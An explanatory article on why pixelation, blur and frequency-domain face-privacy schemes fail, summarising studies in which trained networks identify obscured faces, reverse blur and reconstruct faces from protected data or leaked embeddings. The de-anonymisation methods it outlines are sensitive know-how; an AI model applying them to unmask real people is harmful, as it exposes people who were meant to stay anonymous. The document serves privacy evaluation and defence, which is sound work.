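A blurred face in a newspaper is a different privacy problem from membership inference, because everyone can see the picture and only the person's identity is meant to be secret.

Two ways of protecting people in pictures rely on differences between human and machine vision. The older one blurs or pixelates a face to remove fine detail, so that nobody can identify the person. The newer one removes coarse content, so that people see almost nothing but a machine can still recognise the face from the remaining high-frequency detail.

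### Recognising pixelated faces

In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov tested the older kind. Their attacker knows the method used to obscure a picture and has unobscured photographs of everyone who might be in it. The attacker obscures those photographs in the same way and trains a network to name the person in each.

The larger test used about 66,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, with ten of each person set aside for testing. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, and pixelation replaced each square block with the average of its pixels.

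| Block width in pixels | Blocks across the picture | Right person named | Right person among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixelation | – | 75.49% | 86.06% |
| 4 | 56 | 69.91% | 82.08% |
| 8 | 28 | 65.25% | 79.13% |
| 16 | 14 | 57.56% | 72.23% |

A network kept about three quarters of its accuracy at identifying people in pictures reduced to a grid 14 blocks across, which holds at most 7 cycles per image. Guessing would be right 0.19 percent of the time. In a smaller test with 40 people, a network identified 57.75 percent of faces blurred by YouTube's tool, where guessing would identify 2.5 percent. The researchers couldn't identify the blurred faces by sight.

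The attack works only if the person is on the attacker's list. The YouTube result is also based on just 80 different test photographs. The celebrity photographs came from online articles, so near-copies of the same photograph may have been in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier.

### Why an ordinary recogniser's failure proves little

Suppose a recogniser stores two faces, Anna's [12, 4, 6, 2] and Ben's [9, 9, 5, 5], and labels each picture with the closer one, measured by the sum of squared differences. Pixelating Anna's face by replacing each pair of values with its average gives [8, 8, 4, 4]. This is 40 away from her original face but only 4 away from Ben's, so the recogniser labels it "Ben". Pixelation leaves Ben's face unchanged, so he is still labelled correctly. The recogniser is now right for only one of the two faces, which is no better than guessing,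 so the pixelation seems to have worked.

Two people's faces still differ after pixelation, so a recogniser that stores the pixelated versions can tell them apart every time. A network trained on degraded pictures can do the same, because it learns which of the remaining differences go with which person. Pixelation would prevent recognition only if different people's pixelated faces looked alike.

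*Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) tested pixelation on photographs of house numbers. An ordinary digit classifier got 94.49 percent of the clear digits right, but only 25.87 percent when each digit was reduced to 4 by 4 blocks. A network trained on the pixelated digits got 55.07 percent of them right, so testing only the ordinary classifier would have greatly overstated the protection.

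Their trained network correctly identified 83.54 percent of handwritten digits reduced to a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, and 51.16 percent of those reduced to a 2 by 2 grid. Nine years earlier, McPherson and colleagues had reached 83.42 and 52.13 percent on equally coarse digits. The close match suggests that the information left in the blocks limits accuracy more than the quality of the network does.

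The same mistake can make adversarial perturbations look like protection. Some tools add a small perturbation to a photograph so that friends can recognise the person but face-search engines can't. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested one such tool, TIP-IM, by searching for the same person among 107,676 pictures. An ordinary recogniser ranked the right person first in 3.1 percent of searches, but in 89.6 percent after training on protected pictures of other people.

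*A False Sense of Privacy* (2023) therefore recommends testing any anonymisation method with several recognisers trained on anonymised data.

### Reversing a blur

Gaussian blur weakens the waves in a picture without removing any completely, so anyone who knew the blur and could use exact arithmetic could recover the original by dividing each wave by the fraction that survived. Real software rounds its results, which destroys some of this information. Mahloujifar and colleagues recovered much of the rest by searching for a picture that would match the published blurred one after the same blur was applied. They then gave the results to ordinary classifiers trained on clear pictures.

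| Protection | House numbers read, before reversal | After reversal | Licence-plate characters read, before reversal | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 56.77% | 84.22% | 35% | 88% |
| Stronger blur | 29.57% | 55.41% | 26% | 60% |
| 4 by 4 blocks | 25.87% | 25.88% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

Attempts to reverse pixelation failed because many originals have the same averages. For example, the pixelated row [10, 10, 4, 4] could come from [12, 8, 6, 2] or from [15, 5, 4, 4]. But a picture that nobody can restore may still be recognisable, as the 55 percent result for trained networks shows.

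The researchers avoided identifying real people, so these figures are only indirect evidence about faces. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) tested faces directly and found that 11 of 15 anonymisation methods were at least partly reversible.

### Small faces and surveillance footage

Faces in real footage are often already blurry or tiny. The standard test, TinyFace, has 169,403 pictures that average 20 by 16 pixels, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). In *FaceMoE*, Narayan and Patel (2026) describe a network whose best match was the right person for 76.18 percent of the test pictures.

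People are bad at recognizing faces about this small. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 volunteers whether a sharp mugshot and a shrunken one showed the same man. The volunteers were right 50.7 percent of the time with 10 pixels between the pupils and 35.9 percent of the time with 5. The score at 5 pixels is below chance, probably because the researchers had chosen pairs that were easy to confuse. Average confidence was still above 70 percent at both sizes. A face 16 pixels wide has roughly 7 pixels between the pupils, so machines can often identify faces at sizes where people are guessing, although the machines and the volunteers took different tests.

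Training on low-resolution pictures doesn't always help. Recognisers trained on four million web photographs scored between 72.7 and 75.8 percent on TinyFace before any further training. When Narayan and Patel trained one of them further on TinyFace's small training set, its score fell from 72.74 to 71.32 percent. They attribute such losses to the network forgetting what it had learned from sharp faces. The training method matters, so one failed attempt is weak evidence of what a better method could achieve. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) also found that, among small models needing similar amounts of computation, training and adaptation for low resolution mattered more than the network's design.

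Programs that sharpen a small face are less reliable for identification. Narayan and Patel cite evidence that these programs can invent facial features, so the result may look like somebody else.

Low resolution makes large searches harder. On long-range surveillance video, *FaceMoE* accepted 81.27 percent of true matches when allowed to accept 1 percent of false ones, but only 42.36 percent when allowed 0.01 percent. Even the stricter limit would produce about 4,900 false matches in a gallery of 49 million pictures. The first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match, in Detroit, began with a poor-quality surveillance still and involved a gallery of roughly that size. Missing detail can therefore put other people at risk of being misidentified without reliably hiding the person in the picture.

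### Blurring the faces in ImageNet

Obscuring faces only slightly reduces a network's accuracy at recognising other things. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found 562,626 faces in 243,198 ImageNet pictures, 17 percent of the dataset, though only three of its 1,000 classes are kinds of people. They trained and tested a range of networks on versions of the pictures with the faces obscured. The share of pictures for which the right class was among a network's top five fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points when faces were blurred and 0.7 when they were covered in plain grey. Networks trained on the obscured pictures also adapted to four other tasks about as well as networks trained on the originals.

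Yang and colleagues say that their blur does not guarantee privacy. The weaker blur in the table above used their setting for house numbers, and reversing that blur made 84 percent of the digits readable.

Stronger protection than blur needn't reduce accuracy more. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each face blurred, filled with its own average colour or blacked out. Accuracy fell from 75.85 percent to 74.98, 75.36 and 75.09 percent respectively. The differences between the methods are too small to rank them, but they leave little reason to prefer blur when training a classifier. Blacking out faces did reduce performance slightly more than blur when the task was to work out people's poses.

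### Hiding a face from people but not from machines

Sometimes a machine has to recognise a person without anyone being able to see their face, as when a bank's server checks a customer's identity. P3, an early photo-sharing system, encrypted the strongest parts of each picture and published the rest. People could hardly make anything out in the published part, but neural networks trained by McPherson and colleagues still identified 40 percent of the celebrities at one of P3's recommended settings.

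Later systems train the recogniser on the hidden pictures from the start. They work as follows:

1. The customer's phone enlarges the picture eight times in each direction and cuts it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG also uses. This describes each block with 64 numbers, one for its average brightness and 63 for wave patterns of different frequencies.
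3. It collects the numbers for each pattern from all the blocks into a "channel", which is the same size as the original picture.
4. It discards the strongest channels, which are mostly low-frequency.
5. It adds noise to the remaining channels or picks a few of them at random, and sends the result to the server.

In *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022) discard only the average-brightness channel, which holds 91.6 percent of the energy. They add noise to the other channels, and training determines how much noise each number gets. In *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components*, Mi, Huang and colleagues (2023) discard ten channels and divide the other 54 into six groups of nine. Their system, PartialFace, sends one random group for each picture, with its channels in shuffled order.

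| System | Accuracy on a standard test (LFW) | True matches accepted on a harder test (IJB-C) |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, unprotected | 99.60% | 93.25% |
| Ji and colleagues, protected | 99.48% | 91.22% |
| Mi and colleagues, unprotected | 99.77% | 95.60% |
| Mi and colleagues, protected | 99.80% | 94.93% |

Both groups also trained networks to turn the protected data back into faces. The faces that Ji and colleagues recovered were blurred. Mi and colleagues tested their recovered faces with a recogniser that judged whether two pictures showed the same person, a task where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The recogniser was right 65.35 percent of the time for PartialFace and 79.60 percent for the earlier system. Mi and colleagues took this as evidence of good protection, although some identifying information had clearly survived.

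The enlargement in the first step is a reason to doubt both systems. After it, each block of 8 by 8 pixels covers only one pixel of the original picture. The discarded average is roughly that pixel's brightness, but the other patterns record how brightness slopes towards the neighbouring pixels. Anyone who knows that a row changes by −4, −2 and −4 can rebuild [12, 8, 6, 2] except for its overall brightness. Discarding more channels, adding noise and shuffling all make this harder, but the slopes still contain the coarse content.

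### Later reconstructions

Guo, Qian and colleagues repeated the reconstruction test on PartialFace with a better-trained network of the same general type. A commercial face-matching service, Face++, accepted 100 percent of the recovered faces as the right person, compared with 0.8 percent with an older training method. For MinusFace, a 2024 successor to PartialFace, the figures were 99.8 and 0 percent, so both methods had appeared to protect faces because the earlier attacks were weak.

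*DecoyFace* (2026) describes a system that instead steers reconstruction towards another person's face. This worked against the improved network, whose reconstructions passed as the right person only 1.4 percent of the time. But a second attack by Guo, Qian and colleagues recovers a numerical description of the person's identity and generates a new face from it. Face++ accepted 81 percent of those faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues had to rebuild the DecoyFace system from its published description, so the original might do somewhat better or worse.

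The server's stored records are vulnerable too. A recogniser compares faces by converting each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, generated faces from leaked embeddings and tried them on four other recognisers. Hiding the picture had not protected the embedding. On average, the generated faces passed 84.4 percent of the time for the system of Ji and colleagues and 83.9 percent for PartialFace, compared with 83.7 and 77.2 percent for two ordinary systems with no protection.

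These failures have a common cause. The protected data must contain information that identifies the person, or the server couldn't recognise anyone. An attacker who can run the protection on public photographs can therefore pair each photograph with its protected version and train a network to extract that information. Encryption with a secret key avoids this problem but requires much more computation.

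### What would count as protection

Anyone who claims that a method protects privacy first has to specify who the attacker is and what they know. Mi and colleagues found that an outsider who didn't know the channel groups recovered nothing useful from PartialFace. But every customer's phone needs the list of groups, so it would be hard to keep secret. Guo, Qian and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

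The attacker in the test should train on protected data, using several kinds of network, until further training no longer helps. Even if this attack fails, a better one might succeed. Ruling that out requires a mathematical bound on how well any attack can do, and the bound must be tight enough to be informative.

Ji and colleagues offer a bound based on differential privacy, a standard way of limiting what a noisy output can reveal. If X₁ and X₂ are two faces and E is what the server receives, then

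likelihood of E given X₁ ≤ e^(εd) × likelihood of E given X₂

where d is the largest difference between the faces in any one number, as a fraction of that number's range, and ε is the total "privacy budget". If εd is close to 0, the server can hardly tell the faces apart. But the budget in their main experiments averages 0.5 for each number, and a picture has 112 × 112 × 189, or about 2.4 million, numbers. That makes ε about 1.2 million. Even if two faces never differ by more than 1 percent of the range, εd is nearly 12,000, so the bound rules out practically nothing.

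Mahloujifar and colleagues give a bound for pixelation with added noise. In the simplest case, with one fixed picture of each person, it is

D ≤ αd²/σ²

where D measures how easily an attacker can tell the two published pictures apart (0 means not at all), d is the distance between the originals, σ is the strength of the noise, and α sets how heavily D counts rare but revealing outputs. Suppose two faces of 4 by 4 blocks differ by 0.05 in every block, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Counting each block once, d² is 16 × 0.05² = 0.04. With α = 2 and the noise level in their experiments, σ = 0.04, the bound is 50, which is far too loose to promise anything. Lowering it to 0.1 would take noise of about 0.9, nearly the whole range from black to white. Their experiments agree that the weaker noise adds little, since a trained network still read 49 percent of the house numbers, compared with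 55 percent without noise.

Blacking out the face gives a D of exactly 0 for that part of the picture and lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But the bound doesn't cover the rest of the picture, so the number on a footballer's shirt may still identify them.
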